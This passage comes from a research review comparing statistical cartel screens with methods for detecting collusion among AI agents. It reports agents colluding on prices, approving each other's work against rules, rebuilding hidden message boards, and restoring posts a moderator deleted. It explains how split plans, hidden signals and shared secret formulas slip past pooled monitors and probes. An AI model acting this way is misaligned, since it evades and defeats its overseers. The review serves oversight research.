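The agents' notes suggest a reason. GPT-5.4 mini treated the overseer's price cap as a firm limit and stayed just under it, while DeepSeek aimed to exceed it. Claude described the cap in its notes as something it had discovered about the market. A company that tested a veto on one model could therefore badly misjudge how it would work on another.

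The overseer also could not reliably learn these differences by asking the agents. Anto and Vazquez compared the agents' private notes, public justifications and a form on which the agents disclosed their own conduct. The form was the clearest of the three, but none reliably revealed how an agent had understood the rule. *Faithful yet Collusive* (2026) raises a related doubt about whether an overseer can detect collusion by reading pricing agents' reasoning.

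### Removing the reason to collude

Prevention may work best when it removes whatever led agents to cooperate against the rules. Cahyono (2026), in *Sticky Collusion*, studied pairs of agents that checked each other's work on code. An agent was allowed to accept its partner's work only after reading the complete log of that work. The logs ran to thousands of characters, but each message could hold only 200, so no agent could accept work without breaking the rule. Accepting usually earned more points, and many pairs began to approve each other's work anyway, a mild form of collusion among the agents themselves.

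Cahyono saved 15 such histories for each of three models and resumed them under different conditions. When the agents learned that the rewards had stopped, the three models still colluded in 56, 100 and 97 percent of episodes. Wiping both agents' memories ended the collusion in every history. Deleting only part of the memory, such as past messages or private reflections, left some collusion in eight of the nine combinations of model and deleted part.

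When one partner was replaced with a different model but the rewards continued, collusion resumed within five episodes in 69 of 90 runs. This is further reason to doubt that mixing different models offers much protection on its own.

The most direct remedy was to let agents send complete logs. When Cahyono then planted faulty work, the formerly colluding agents accepted it in only 2 of 135 cases. Widening the channel between agents ended the collusion here, though most proposals would narrow that channel. OpenAI's tests in July had a similar flaw, since nearly all the tasks the agents discussed with one another were ones no model had ever solved. Dropping those tasks would have removed much of the reason to cheat, without anyone having to read a transcript.

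### Can a reward reach an AI instance?

Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking the Secret*, designed a leniency program for AI agents. Each agent pays a deposit *D* when it joins the system. If *n* agents collude and one reports the plan before it does damage, the informant receives the deposits of the others:

reward = (*n* − 1)*D*.

With four colluders and a deposit of 1,000, the informant would gain 3,000. The informant reports anonymously and puts up a second deposit, which it loses if the accusation proves false. The system checks a report by watching whether the accused agents do what the informant predicted.

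In their main simulations, Liu and colleagues assigned the role of informant in advance, so those runs did not test whether an agent would choose it. In other runs, the models decided for themselves. With no deposit at stake, every agent colluded. With a deposit of 1,000, 63 percent of DeepSeek agents colluded, and this rose to 85 percent without anonymity. With a deposit of 500, removing the reward raised the collusion rate among GPT agents from 53 to 67 percent.

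A large reward also encourages false accusations. An agent that accuses three innocent agents gains 3,000 if the system believes it and loses 1,000 if not, so lying yields a net gain on average if the system believes it more than a quarter of the time. If it accuses nine, that threshold falls to a tenth. Idowu and colleagues add that agents might take turns colluding and reporting to collect rewards.

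The more basic objection is that Liu and colleagues assume each agent wants to maximize its own payoff. In the example of firms A and B, leniency works because A would rather see B pay the fine. Two instances of one model working toward the same goal may have no such preference, and an instance that is about to end has little use for a reward. Idowu and colleagues note that agents may even collude without anything like awareness of it, and they would then have nothing to confess. In the July attack, METR found no agent that tried to alert a human, though nobody had offered the agents a reward for doing so.

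Idowu and colleagues also suggest dedicated informants, separate agents whose only job is to catch the others. These informants would not need to take part in a plan or betray anyone. But an agent that watches many others for suspicious correlations is itself a cross-episode monitor, so this proposal depends on the pooled evidence that prevention was supposed to make less necessary.

### Why prevention still needs detection

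Informants have become less forthcoming even among human cartels. The fall in leniency applications that helped turn authorities toward screens began before the pandemic. Pachnou and Westrik report that the average number per jurisdiction was 42 percent lower in 2019 than in 2015. Detection and confession also support each other. In the invented example, raising the risk of detection from 10 to 30 percent would make it worth reporting even a partner who was certain to stay silent. Something similar happened in See-Gaster, where Implenia and Walo confessed only after the screen had led to raids.

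Limits on memory and communication can interfere with legitimate work in a way that sealed bids do not. Honest bidders have no need to discuss their prices, but agents working on one project often need to share notes, files and results. Wiping their memories after every episode would also erase what they had learned about the job. Idowu and colleagues warn that limits on communication can hinder legitimate cooperation, and that agents may get around them by signaling through the timing or order of their actions.

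A company may also fail to recognize a channel until agents use it. OpenAI's agents had access to Artifactory because they needed software packages. Even after OpenAI closed the route behind the agents' first message board, the agents had a new board a day after testing resumed.

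## Whether a split plan leaves a trace that statistics can find

Prevention and informants will miss some plans, so overseers also need to know when evidence pooled across episodes can reveal one. That depends mostly on how much the parts of the plan stand out from ordinary work and how much ordinary work is mixed in with them.

### The arithmetic of pooling

Suppose a monitor gives every episode a suspicion score, scaled so that innocent episodes average 0 with a standard deviation of 1. If the scores are independent, their variances add up, so the sum over *N* innocent episodes has a standard deviation of √*N*. A split plan raises the scores of its own episodes by a total of *H*, for example by 1 point in each of 40 episodes. The sum then stands

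*z* = *H* / √*N*

standard deviations above normal.

With *H* = 40, the plan stands out by 4 standard deviations in a pool of 100 linked episodes, but by only 0.4 in a pool of 10,000. If the overseer investigates every pool more than 3 standard deviations above normal, about one innocent pool in 740 will cause a false alarm. The overseer would catch the plan 84 percent of the time in the small pool and 0.5 percent of the time in the large one.

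Linking the right episodes therefore matters more than collecting many of them. Cutting the pool from 10,000 episodes to the right 100 helps as much as making the plan ten times as suspicious. Linking the wrong episodes weakens the signal, and a pool of 100 that contains only half of the plan has a *z* of 2. *What Do Collusion Probes Read?* (Mohsin and Rahman, 2026) describes an experiment consistent with this arithmetic, in which Makins and colleagues split an attack across several instances of a model. The attack got past monitors that checked one instance at a time, unless the defender knew which instances belonged together.

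By the same formula, an agent must keep *H* below √*N* to stay within one standard deviation of normal. That limit is 10 in a pool of 100 and 1,000 in a pool of a million, so an agent can hide more as traffic grows, although the limit grows more slowly than the traffic. The stateful monitor's loss of accuracy in heavier traffic fits this pattern.

*H* measures suspicion, so a part that looks exactly like ordinary work adds nothing to it, however much damage that part helps to cause. Adding up scores can therefore only find plans whose parts look at least slightly odd.

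### The square-root law

*Limits of Reliable Communication with Low Probability of Detection on AWGN Channels* (Bash, Goeckel and Towsley, 2012) proves a similar limit for hidden radio messages. A sender, Alice, wants to reach Bob without a warden, Willie, noticing that she is transmitting. Willie's receiver picks up random background noise, and Alice hides a weak signal in it. Over *n* time slots, the noise power that Willie measures adds up to about *nσ*², give or take an amount proportional to √*n*. The total power Alice can add without being noticed therefore also grows only in proportion to √*n*.

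The proof tracks Willie's two kinds of error. Let *α* be his chance of a false alarm and *β* his chance of missing a real transmission. Pure guessing gives *α* + *β* = 1. If Alice transmits with a low average power *P*, then even Willie's best possible test satisfies

*α* + *β* ≥ 1 − (*P* / 2*σ*²) √(*n*/2).

To keep the right-hand side close to 1, Alice must shrink *P* in proportion to 1/√*n*. For example, to keep it at 0.9, she can use about 0.28 percent of the noise power in each slot over 10,000 slots, but only 0.028 percent over a million. With a hundred times as many slots, she can use ten times as much power in total and send about ten times as many bits. If her message grows any faster than √*n*, then in the long run either Willie almost certainly detects her or Bob cannot read it reliably.

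A similar law holds for messages hidden in images or other files, where a sender can safely alter about √*n* of *n* symbols. *Hiding Information in Noise* (Bash, Goeckel and colleagues, 2015) traces the resemblance to the mathematics of statistical testing, which also produces *H*/√*N*. *Steganalysis of Adaptive Covert Collusion in Tool-Using Agent Populations* (Ghanem, 2026) applies this theory to AI agents that different organizations run on a shared platform. For instance, suppliers' agents might rig bids through small conventions in phrasing or timing. Ghanem predicts a rate of hidden communication below which an observer who sees only the agents' behavior can do no better than guess. He has designed an experiment to find this limit but has not yet measured it. He also notes that current detection methods largely miss messages spread across sessions.

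### What the law assumes

The square-root law's main assumption is that Willie knows the normal noise level and that it stays constant. If he is unsure of the noise level, Alice's hidden traffic can grow in proportion to *n* instead of √*n*, as He, Yan and colleagues (2016) explain in *On Covert Communication with Noise Uncertainty*.

The same problem affects the pooled suspicion score. Suppose the average innocent score drifts upward by 0.04 because users have started a new kind of project. The sum then rises by 0.04*N*, which is 0.4 standard deviations in a pool of 100 and 4 in a pool of 10,000. The plan with *H* = 40 did the reverse, raising the sum by 4 standard deviations in the small pool and 0.4 in the large one. In the large pool, the alarm therefore goes off for the harmless drift but not for the plan. If the overseer tolerates drifts of this size, the amount a plan can hide grows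 in proportion to *N*.

*Covert Communication in the Presence of an Uninformed Jammer* (2016) points out that Willie can measure the noise when Alice is not transmitting. To do the same, an AI overseer would need a set of episodes it knows to be innocent. Ghanem uses episodes like these as controls to set his alarm threshold. Such episodes are harder to obtain if the overseer suspects that a model has been misbehaving since its release.

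The arithmetic also assumes that episodes are independent. If every pair of innocent scores has a correlation of just 0.01, the sum over 10,000 episodes has a standard deviation of about 1,005 instead of 100, and the plan's *z* falls from 0.4 to 0.04. In the pool of 100, *z* falls only from 4 to 2.8, which is another reason to prefer small, well-linked pools.

Other assumptions are that Alice and Bob share a secret, such as a list of the slots they will use, and that Willie knows the period in which they might transmit. If he has to watch for much longer than the transmission lasts, Alice can send more.

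The law also doesn't hold in every version of the problem. *Reliable Deniable Communication* (2013) points to versions in which hidden content grows in proportion to *n*. This can happen when the sender knows the full statistical distribution of ordinary material and can produce messages that match it exactly. An AI agent may be unusually well placed to do this, because other copies of the same model produce much of the ordinary material that a monitor sees.

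### A few weak signals among many

Adding up every score is a poor way to find a plan that involves only a few episodes in a large pool. An alternative is higher criticism, a test the statistician John Tukey proposed in 1976, which compares the number of significant results with the number expected by chance. He told his students about a psychologist who had run 250 tests and was proud that 11 were significant at the 5 percent level, when chance alone would produce 12.5 on average.

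Donoho and Jin (2004), in *Higher criticism for detecting sparse heterogeneous mixtures*, extended the idea to many significance levels at once. If *F*(*α*) is the share of *n* tests that are significant at level *α*, their statistic is

HC = max over *α* of √*n* (*F*(*α*) − *α*) / √(*α*(1 − *α*)).

The higher criticism test measures the excess of high scores over the number expected by chance at each cut-off, and keeps the largest excess. "Higher Criticism for Detecting Sparse Heterogeneous Mixtures" gives detecting covert communications as one use, where a few radio frequencies carry slightly more power than usual and nobody knows which.

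One simulation used a million scores, with 1,000 of them shifted upward by about 2.04. The shifts total 2,040 and the standard deviation of the sum is √*N*, or 1,000, so the sum is only about 2 standard deviations above its expected value without a plan. But about 22.5 innocent scores would land above 4.08 by chance, give or take 4.7, and the shifted scores add about 21 more, an excess of 4.4 standard deviations. Higher criticism takes the largest excess across many cut-offs, so it would typically reach about 2.3 even in a pool with no plan, still well below 4.4. A reviewer who read the 43 episodes above the cut-off would find nearly half of them guilty, compared with 0.1 percent of the whole pool.

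The best cut-off here is twice the size of the shift, which Donoho and Jin call surprising. Scores that high are rare in both groups, but much rarer in the innocent group.

Donoho and Jin also describe the boundary beyond which no test can work. If *n*^(1−*β*) of the *n* scores are shifted, each shift must exceed √(2*ρ* ln *n*), where

*ρ* = *β* − ½ for *β* between ½ and ¾, and *ρ* = (1 − √(1 − *β*))² for *β* between ¾ and 1.

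The table applies this to a pool of a million episodes.

| Guilty episodes in a million | Smallest detectable shift in each | *z* of the summed score at that shift |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 2.15 | 0.21 |
| 32 | 2.63 | 0.08 |
| 10 | 3.11 | 0.03 |

The sum is useless in all three rows, and Donoho and Jin prove that Fisher's classic method, which adds up the logarithms of all the p-values, also fails in this range. The boundary is exact only as *n* grows without limit. Near the boundary, higher criticism may need an enormous number of episodes.

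So an overseer can sometimes find a plan in a huge pool without linking any episodes, if each part stands out by two or three standard deviations. The plan in the first example would still go undetected, because each of its 40 episodes among 10,000 is shifted by only 1 standard deviation and would need a shift of about 1.35.

According to *Steganographer Identification* (2019), theory suggests that the best way to hide a message in a collection of images is likely to be either to pack it into as few images as possible or to spread it as thinly as possible. For an AI agent, packing a plan into a few episodes risks a flag from a per-episode monitor, while spreading it thinly requires more episodes and more ways to carry instructions between them.

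Higher criticism depends even more on a known baseline than the sum does, because it relies on the rarest scores. If scores from innocent episodes spread 4 percent more widely than the overseer believes, about 43 in a million will exceed 4.08 even if there is no plan.

### When only the relation between agents changes

A plan can also leave each agent's own record looking normal. For example, two bidding agents might each choose a high price half the time but always make the same choice. Each record alone would look like a series of coin flips, but comparing the two records would expose the coordination, because independent agents would match 20 times in a row with a probability of (1/2)²⁰, about one in a million.

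*Collusion with Competitive Marginals* (Xu, Wu et al., 2026) proves a general version of this. The paper splits each bid into a part explained by public information and a remainder. The colluding agents feed public data about each round into the same secret formula and base the remainder on its output, which looks random to everyone else. They exchange no messages, and each agent's bids have exactly the distribution they would have under competition.

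If a colluder's history is statistically identical to an honest agent's, any test that uses only one agent's history will flag both equally often. A test with a 5 percent false positive rate will therefore have 5 percent recall, no matter how much data it uses. In simulations, six statistics on a single bidder's record had AUCs between 0.50 and 0.55, while a test that compared pairs of bidders detected the collusion every time, given enough rounds.

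Such matching can save the agents money even though neither changes its own pattern of bids. In the auctions that Xu and colleagues study, the highest bidder wins and pays the amount it bid. Suppose two agents each bid somewhere between 0 and 1, with every value equally likely. The higher bid averages 2/3 if they bid independently and 1/2 if they always bid the same amount, so matching reduces the seller's average revenue by a quarter.

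The result holds only if the agents have a fresh shared value in every round. If the value partly carries over, each agent's bids start to resemble its previous bids. In one simulation with a moderately persistent value, the remainders in consecutive rounds had a correlation of 0.40, which a test on one agent can detect.

Pairwise tests become harder to interpret when there are many agents. Two thousand agents form almost two million pairs, so about two pairs would match 20 times in a row by chance. Extending the record to 40 rounds solves that problem, because the probability that a given pair matches every time by chance falls to about one in a trillion. But longer records don't help if honest agents are not independent of each other.

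### Innocent reasons to match

Copies of one model may behave similarly because they reason alike. Xu and colleagues tested this with 20 language models, each running under three different prompts, in 200 rounds of a simulated auction. They removed the variation in bids that six features of each order could explain, then correlated what was left. At a low temperature, a setting that makes a model's output less random, the average correlation was 0.053 between two agents running the same model and 0.0001 between agents running different models.

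A correlation of 0.053 is too small to notice in 200 rounds. But after about 3,200 rounds it would be 3 standard deviations above zero, and a test that assumed independence would flag pairs of agents that had never agreed on anything. The correlation varied between developers' models and disappeared at high temperatures. A company could therefore reduce it by running its agents at a higher temperature, though that might also affect their work.

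Real markets can contain much more innocent dependence. Xu and colleagues examined 77,684 bids by 39 bidders in an auction where computer programs compete to assemble blocks of transactions for the cryptocurrency Ethereum. They removed pairs of bidders known to share an operator, which is legal and common there. Of the remaining pairs, 5 percent had a correlation above 0.81. When they also removed pairs that bid at nearly the same time, 5 percent of the rest had a correlation above 0.50. A pairwise screen with a 5 percent false positive rate would therefore have to ignore correlations below 0.81 in the first group and below 0.50 in the second.

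More data did not lower this floor. When the team cut the number of rounds for a fixed set of pairs to a thirtieth, chance correlations rose sharply but the real ones hardly changed. The team estimates that five colluding bidders could take about 4.6 percent of the sellers' revenue while staying at the lower threshold. These bidders are not language models, and the team assumed that the remaining pairs were honest. If some of those pairs were colluding, the true floor is lower.

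Correlation was more useful for linking bidders who shared an operator. It distinguished pairs with the same operator from other pairs, with an AUC of 0.95, although the known pairs came from only six operators. An overseer might also use correlation to find accounts that belong to the same person, before asking whether that person has done anything wrong.

### Reading what pricing agents write

An AI overseer can also check whether agents mention coordination in their reasoning. *Faithful yet Collusive* tested nine language models as sellers in simulated markets, each with two or three sellers and lasting 300 rounds. The agents pursued profit, and no human had divided a harmful task among them. For each run, the researchers drew a graph of the causes an agent mentioned in its reasoning, such as a rival's price affecting its own, and compared it with a graph of the causes they found in its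 behavior using statistical tests.

With two sellers, Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 0.98 and GPT-5 scored 0.56 on a scale where 0 is the competitive level of profit and 1 is the monopoly level. GPT-5's explanations matched its behavior better than any other model's, so an overseer looking for agents whose explanations did not fit their actions would have given it a low priority. Across the nine models, the researchers found no significant link between collusion and a poor match.

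The results are weaker than the claim in the study's subtitle that monitoring written reasoning "cannot detect collusion." Claude Sonnet 4.5, the most collusive model, openly expressed cooperative intent in its reasoning, so someone reading for intent could have noticed it. The researchers also sorted statements of intent by keywords, which may miss agents that coordinate in other words. The study does show that accurate reasoning is not evidence of innocent pricing.

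An earlier experiment found signs of coordination in both sellers' reasoning and their prices. In *Evaluating LLM Agent Collusion in Double Auctions* (Agrawal, Teo and colleagues, 2025), five GPT-4.1 sellers traded with five buyers for 30 rounds. A language model that read the sellers' reasoning but not their messages found more coordination when the sellers could message each other. In those sessions, their asking prices also drew closer together over time, which is the pattern variance screens are designed to detect. But prices can converge in a competitive market too, and the sellers who could message each other made less profit overall than those who couldn't.

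In another test by Agrawal and colleagues, the average trade price fell from $90.52 to $86.24 when sellers knew that an overseer was reading their messages. When a message from the chief executive also threatened to shut down sellers with low margins, the price rose to $96.16, almost exactly what it was under the same threat without an overseer.

### A statistical test on a real swarm

The agents on the German wiki coordinated publicly and on their own initiative. They identified themselves as OpenAI models and used the wiki to share answers to timed research questions, while a volunteer moderator tried to delete their posts. Murtuza analyzed the public logs, which contain 14,591 page revisions under about 3,100 names.

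His main tool was a permutation test. He listed every pair of edits made to the same page within 24 hours of each other and counted the pairs made by two different agents. He then shuffled the agents' names at random 2,000 times, recounting each time. If the real count were higher than nearly all the shuffled counts, it would mean that different agents edited the same page within 24 hours of each other more often than chance predicts.

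Murtuza's first run seemed to show that, with a p-value of about 0.0005. He then noticed that all 2,286,667 pairs in his list involved two different agents, because his program had discarded the single-agent pairs before the test began. Since the real count was already the highest possible, no shuffle could exceed it, and the test would have indicated coordination whatever the data contained.

After he corrected this and excluded a few very busy pages, 24,052 of 27,162 pairs involved two agents, significantly fewer than in the shuffles. The agents tended to make several edits in a row to a page they were already working on, and this ordinary habit outweighed any clustering between agents.

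But the agents were clearly coordinating. About 32 percent of the revisions in his final analysis contained messages passing information to others, and 53 different agents restored pages that the moderator had deleted. The test missed this because it measured who edited a page shortly after whom, and the evidence was in what the agents wrote.

Murtuza describes three other kinds of error, which mostly hid real behavior instead of inventing it:

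- He gave each revision only one label, the first that fitted, so common labels crowded out rare ones and four kinds of behavior appeared never to occur.
- Two of the files wrote page names differently, so his program matched none of the 5,217 recorded deletions to a page. After the repair, it matched 3,969.
- He removed the wiki's front page from every analysis because its heavy traffic distorted the pairwise test, and so lost one of the main sites of the conflict.

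His search for messages had also failed at first. He searched for general words such as "send" and "reply" and found 33 messages. After reading a sample of posts, he learned that the agents used words like "relay" and "cohort," and he then found 4,320. Someone relying on the first list of words would have concluded that the agents hardly communicated.

### Reading agents' internal states

If agents avoid mentioning a plan, an overseer with access to the model can look for it in the model's activations, the numbers it computes while writing. A probe is a small classifier trained to recognize a pattern in these activations. *Detecting Multi-Agent Collusion Through Multi-Agent Interpretability* (2026) introduced NARCBench, a benchmark for such probes. The paper's analysis suggests that no single way of combining the agents' probe scores will be best for every group of colluders, and none was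 best across the experiments.

Early results on this and other tests looked excellent. *Beyond the Transcript* (2026) reports that a monitor of bidding agents reached an AUC of 0.993 when all the agents ran the same model and 0.854 when they ran different models. Mohsin and Rahman suspected that some published probes were detecting the wrong thing.

One benchmark consists of simulated discussions, most of them in committees of three to eight agents. The agents talk for four rounds and then vote between two options, one of which the evidence supports. In 1,000 of the discussions, the experimenters secretly instruct some agents to push for the other option without anyone noticing, so the agents carry out together a plan they were given.

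The first problem was that published tests often scored a discussion after the vote. A rule that flags any group in which someone voted for the wrong option has an AUC of 0.99 at that point, but it detects nothing before the vote, when an alarm would be most useful.

The second problem was that the NARCBench method had apparently learned to recognize agents that had been told to collude, whether or not they complied. Mohsin and Rahman added agents that received the same secret instruction and refused it, and the method could not tell them from the colluders (AUC 0.46). Their own best probe caught 86 percent of attempts before the vote, with a false positive rate of 1 percent. But when they removed the instruction from the text that the model read, the probe's AUC for telling colluders from refusers fell from 1.00 to 0.61.

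The third problem was the comparison that had made probes seem far better than monitors that read the discussion. In 57 percent of attempts, no colluder argued for the wrong option in public before the vote. The discussion contained so little evidence that the best reader of public positions Mohsin and Rahman could build caught only 5 percent of attempts. However, most of the attempts without such public arguments failed.

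They then tried to detect the agents' decisions. They gave agents identical instructions, let each choose whether to join, and trained a probe on the difference between those that joined and those that refused. With the instruction removed, this probe distinguished the two groups with an AUC of 0.73. At a 1 percent false positive rate, its best version caught 45 percent of attempts in the committees and 49 percent in the other discussions, which were about proposed code changes.

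In their last test, Mohsin and Rahman trained the goal into some agents' weights, so that no prompt mentioned it. This test comes closest to agents with a plan of their own. The stronger probe ranked these agents above ordinary ones almost perfectly, with an AUC of 0.995. But at the threshold that had previously given a 1 percent false positive rate, it also flagged 21 to 28 percent of the innocent groups. The probe trained on decisions flagged no innocent groups and caught 14 percent of the guilty ones. The agents had learned the goal from examples of colluding agents, so the probes may have been partly detecting traces of that training.

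On recorded cases where agents colluded without being told to, the probe did no better than chance, while a simple word-counting classifier had an AUC of 0.89. Those agents had discussed their collusion openly.

### How AI instances differ from firms

Two road builders have different owners, machines and order books, so any connection between their bids that costs do not explain is suspicious. Instances of one model share their training, and often their instructions, so some connection between their actions is normal. They can also coordinate without meeting, which See-Gaster's road builders could not do. However, proof that one instance was pursuing a harmful plan is evidence about every other copy, while one builder's confession is weaker evidence about builders outside its cartel.

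AI companies also have better records than Britain's competition authority, which struggles to obtain losing bids. A company that runs its own agents can keep every message, command and file they produce, and later test for connections that no one had thought of at the time. The wiki logs show that this still takes a lot of work, even when the agents make no effort to hide.

The most powerful advantage may be that an AI overseer can run an episode again, whereas an authority cannot repeat a tender to see what a firm would have bid if it had never met its rivals. The overseer can restore an agent's starting point, remove a note that another instance left in a shared folder, and see whether the agent behaves differently. If the agent takes an action 60 percent of the time with the note and 50 percent without it, about 440 runs of each version would produce a difference of 3 standard deviations.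 The monitor in *Beyond the Transcript* uses a related idea, estimating how much one agent's influence changes the range of actions another is likely to take.

Reruns could even expose the agents that always match. Suppose both agents set their price by applying a secret formula to the tender's reference number. Nobody can see this in one agent's past bids, but an overseer could give that agent the same tender again with a new reference number, which should make no difference to an honest bidder. If the agent's price keeps changing when the number is changed, and stays the same when the number is kept, the overseer has found the dependence without examining the second agent.

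Such experiments have limits. Websites, prices and other agents may have changed since the original episode, and an agent might recognize a rerun as a test. Language models also react to irrelevant details, so the overseer would need to know how much a new number changes an innocent agent's behavior.

That last difficulty is the greatest disadvantage compared with detecting bid rigging, because AI overseers have no agreed model of normal behavior. Economists can at least start from an equation that predicts a bid from distance, capacity and workload. No such equation exists for a week of programming, and the tasks, prompts and models keep changing. When Mohsin and Rahman moved a probe from committee discussions to code review, a threshold meant to give 1 percent false alarms gave 2.5 percent, and a move in the other direction gave 4 percent. They could correct this by resetting the threshold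 on honest discussions of the new kind. An overseer could similarly run an older, trusted model on the same tasks to learn what innocent work looks like, but ordinary differences between the two models would then look suspicious.

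## How often statistical screens accuse the innocent

Economists know more about how honest firms bid than anyone knows about how innocent AI agents behave, but their cartel screens still flag many honest tenders. Suppose an authority screens 10,000 tenders, cartels have rigged 2 percent of them, and the screen has 80 percent recall and a 20 percent false positive rate. It flags 160 of the 200 rigged tenders and 1,960 of the 9,800 honest ones. Precision is 160 out of 2,120, or about 7.5 percent, so most flagged tenders are honest.

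The authority still learns something from the screen. A flagged tender is almost four times as likely to be rigged as an average one, and the risk for an unflagged tender drops to about 0.5 percent. But better recall would hardly improve precision, since even catching all 200 rigged tenders would raise it to only 9 percent. Cutting the false positive rate from 20 to 2 percent would raise precision to 45 percent.

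The 2 percent base rate is invented. Nobody knows the true rate, because authorities can count only the cartels they catch. If cartels rigged 20 percent of tenders, the original screen's precision would be 50 percent.

### Tests on known cartels

Most published error rates come from sets of tenders in which investigators already know which ones a cartel rigged. According to the OECD's background note on screening, Huber and Imhof's machine-learning method correctly classified more than 80 percent of tenders for Swiss road contracts. It still did so without the two most useful screens, which suggests that the screens overlap a good deal.

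Screens perform worse when honest outsiders bid in a rigged tender. Wallimann and colleagues compared their method of screening small groups of bids with Huber and Imhof's method and with the fixed cut-offs from the St. Gallen study. The table gives the share of tenders each method classified correctly.

| Data | Fixed cut-offs | Huber and Imhof's method | Screens on groups of bids |
|---|---|---|---|
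| Ticino, with simulated outsiders | About 50% with three outsiders | 72–84% | 77–86% |
| See-Gaster and Graubünden, with real outsiders | About 50% | 61–77% | 67–84% |
| See-Gaster and Graubünden, without outsiders | Little better | 81–83% | 81–83% |

Regrouping the bids helped most when there were many outsiders. With five simulated outsiders per tender, it cut the error rate by 43 percent compared with Huber and Imhof's method.

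A single classification rate does not show which kind of error a screen makes. The fixed cut-offs erred mostly by missing cartels. They flagged only 15 percent of the rigged Ticino tenders with three simulated outsiders, and 8 to 14 percent of the rigged tenders with real ones. The cut-offs still led COMCO to the See-Gaster cartel, because firms that rig enough tenders together can stand out as a group even if the screen misses most of those tenders.

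### Why test samples flatter a screen

*Public procurement cartels* (Fazekas, Tóth and colleagues, 2025) reports the largest test so far, covering 73 proven cartels in Bulgaria, France, Hungary, Latvia, Portugal, Spain and Sweden. The researchers used public records, which in most of these countries omit losing bids, so they relied on cruder signs, such as the number of bids, the number of buyers a firm sells to, subcontracting, joint bids, and how well prices follow Benford's law. They labeled 6,548 contracts collusive because convicted firms had won them while their cartel was running, and another 9,068 honest because the same firms had won them after the cartel ended.

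A model trained and tested on a single cartel was 93 to 97 percent accurate. A random forest was less accurate on many cartels, and its accuracy depended on how much information it already had about the cartels in the test.

| What the model had to classify | Accuracy | AUC | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Other contracts from cartels in its training data | 84% | 0.90 | 11.5% |
| Contracts from cartels it had never seen | 72% | 0.66 | 43% |
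| Contracts from a country it had never seen | 69% | 0.58 | 20% |

Fazekas and colleagues describe their best models as 70 to 84 percent accurate. An authority searching for unknown cartels should expect the lower end of that range, which is not far above the accuracy of calling every contract honest. That would have been right for 58 percent of the sample, or 63 percent if each country counted equally. The false positive rate was lower for unseen countries than for unseen cartels, but with an AUC of 0.58 in unseen countries, the model was only slightly better than chance at ranking collusive contracts above honest ones.

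Precision, the share of flagged contracts that are collusive, also depends on how common collusion is in the sample. In one test set, about 40 percent of the contracts were collusive. The model flagged 1,198 contracts, of which 964 were collusive, for a precision of 80 percent. Its recall was 81 percent and its false positive rate was 13 percent. If only 2 percent of contracts were collusive, the same recall and false positive rate would give a precision of 11 percent, because the model would wrongly flag many more honest contracts for each collusive one it caught. With the 43 percent false positive rate for unseen cartels, precision would be below 5 percent even if the model caught every collusive contract.

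Fazekas and colleagues then applied their model to 3.3 million contracts, almost all of unknown status. The average predicted risk was 44 percent, and they conclude that potentially colluding firms won about a third of the contracts. The training sample probably influenced these figures a lot, because 42 percent of its contracts were collusive and a model trained on such a mix tends to predict a similar share in other data. The average predicted risk fell when the team added contracts from before the cartels began as further non-collusive examples.

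The top third of the 3.3 million contracts scored above 64 percent. A score of 64 percent means odds of about 1.8 to 1, roughly 2.5 times the odds in the training sample. If the true base rate were 2 percent, multiplying the base-rate odds by 2.5 would give a real risk of only about 5 percent. An authority could still use the scores to decide which markets to examine first, because that requires only a ranking.

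Some of the model's apparent errors may be errors in the labels. A convicted firm may have competed honestly for some contracts while its cartel was running, or kept colluding after the authority intervened. The collusive contracts are older than the honest ones from the same firms, so the model could have learned changes over time that have nothing to do with collusion. Those changes probably don't fully explain its accuracy, because adding the contracts from before the cartels lowered accuracy only slightly in the first two tests and raised it in the third.

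### The record in the field

Authorities publish much less about how their screens perform in real use. The OECD found that even those that announce a screen rarely give its success rate.

South Korea has published the most about how its screen performed. The Korea Fair Trade Commission (KFTC) launched an automated bid-screening system called BRIAS in January 2006. By September 2015 it had uncovered three cases of bid rigging, although it flagged as many as 1,000 suspicious bids a year, according to the KFTC's 2022 report to the OECD. The early system scored every kind of tender on the same four measures, which included the number of bidders and the winning price as a share of the buyer's estimate. The scores were unreliable for contracts that combined design and construction, because firms compete for these largely on quality and have to recover heavy design costs in their prices. The system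 also examined each bid separately instead of grouping tenders for the same product, so investigators had to sort through a long list.

The KFTC completed a rebuilt version of the system in January 2018, with different measures for different kinds of tender. Each bid receives a score out of 100. For ordinary purchases, a winning price of at least 99 percent of the estimate adds 40 points. If a bid scores above 85, the system looks at three years of tenders for the same product, and this history makes up 30 percent of the final score. The number of bids scoring 85 or more fell from 1,227 in 2017 to 297 in 2021. Of the 26 cases the KFTC opened on its own initiative between 2018 and 2021, nine ended in fines and four in warnings. It does not explain what happened to the other 13.

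In June 2026 the KFTC told the OECD that BRIAS had led to ten cases with penalties in eight years. One of the ten was a 2022 case about manhole covers for an electricity company. If the KFTC counted cases the same way in both reports, the system has produced only about one successful case since 2021.

We can't calculate precision from these numbers. One case may cover many flagged bids, and the KFTC does not investigate most of the bids that BRIAS flags. A single officer with other duties chooses which ones to pursue. Some of the uninvestigated bids may therefore come from real cartels, and the KFTC does not report how many flagged bids turned out to be honest.

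In Brazil, CADE began its best-documented case with a much smaller group of firms. A staff member first noticed signs of coordination between two bidders, according to CADE's full note to the OECD, though CADE's summary credits only its Cérebro software. CADE then identified 55 companies that had links to those two or behaved similarly, and screened only the tenders these companies had entered, which produced the 16 suspects. Before asking for searches, CADE also checked whether rivals had submitted identical sealed bids or bid from the same internet address. Police carried out the searches in October 2018, and CADE opened its proceedings in September 2021.

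CADE started with connected companies, which raised the base rate before it ran any statistics. If 30 percent of such companies were guilty, even the screen in the opening example would have a precision of 63 percent. CADE eventually brought proceedings against 42 companies, but its tribunal had not ruled on their guilt by the time of the note in November 2022. The note does not include the total number of Cérebro's flags.

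The perfect record that COMCO, Switzerland's competition authority, reported to the OECD for its screen rests on one case. The firms the screen identified all belonged to the same cartel, so this is closer to one success than to six. The screen flagged 80 tenders in the canton of St. Gallen, and 59 of them were outside the region where COMCO found the cartel. COMCO's account does not include how many of those 59 were honest.

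Even less evidence is available from the United Kingdom. The Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) withdrew an earlier screening tool, partly because of trouble importing and preparing the data. It has published no count of flags and false alarms for the new tool it is testing.

### Innocent reasons for a suspicious pattern

Shared costs can make honest bids look rigged. Suppose several builders buy asphalt from the same plant at the same price, and asphalt makes up 60 percent of a job's cost. If their other costs vary by 10 percent, their bids will vary by only 4 percent, below the 6 percent cut-off that Imhof's team used in St. Gallen. The team's second screen, the relative distance, would clear many of these tenders, because a shared cost does not by itself create a gap between the winning bid and the losing ones.

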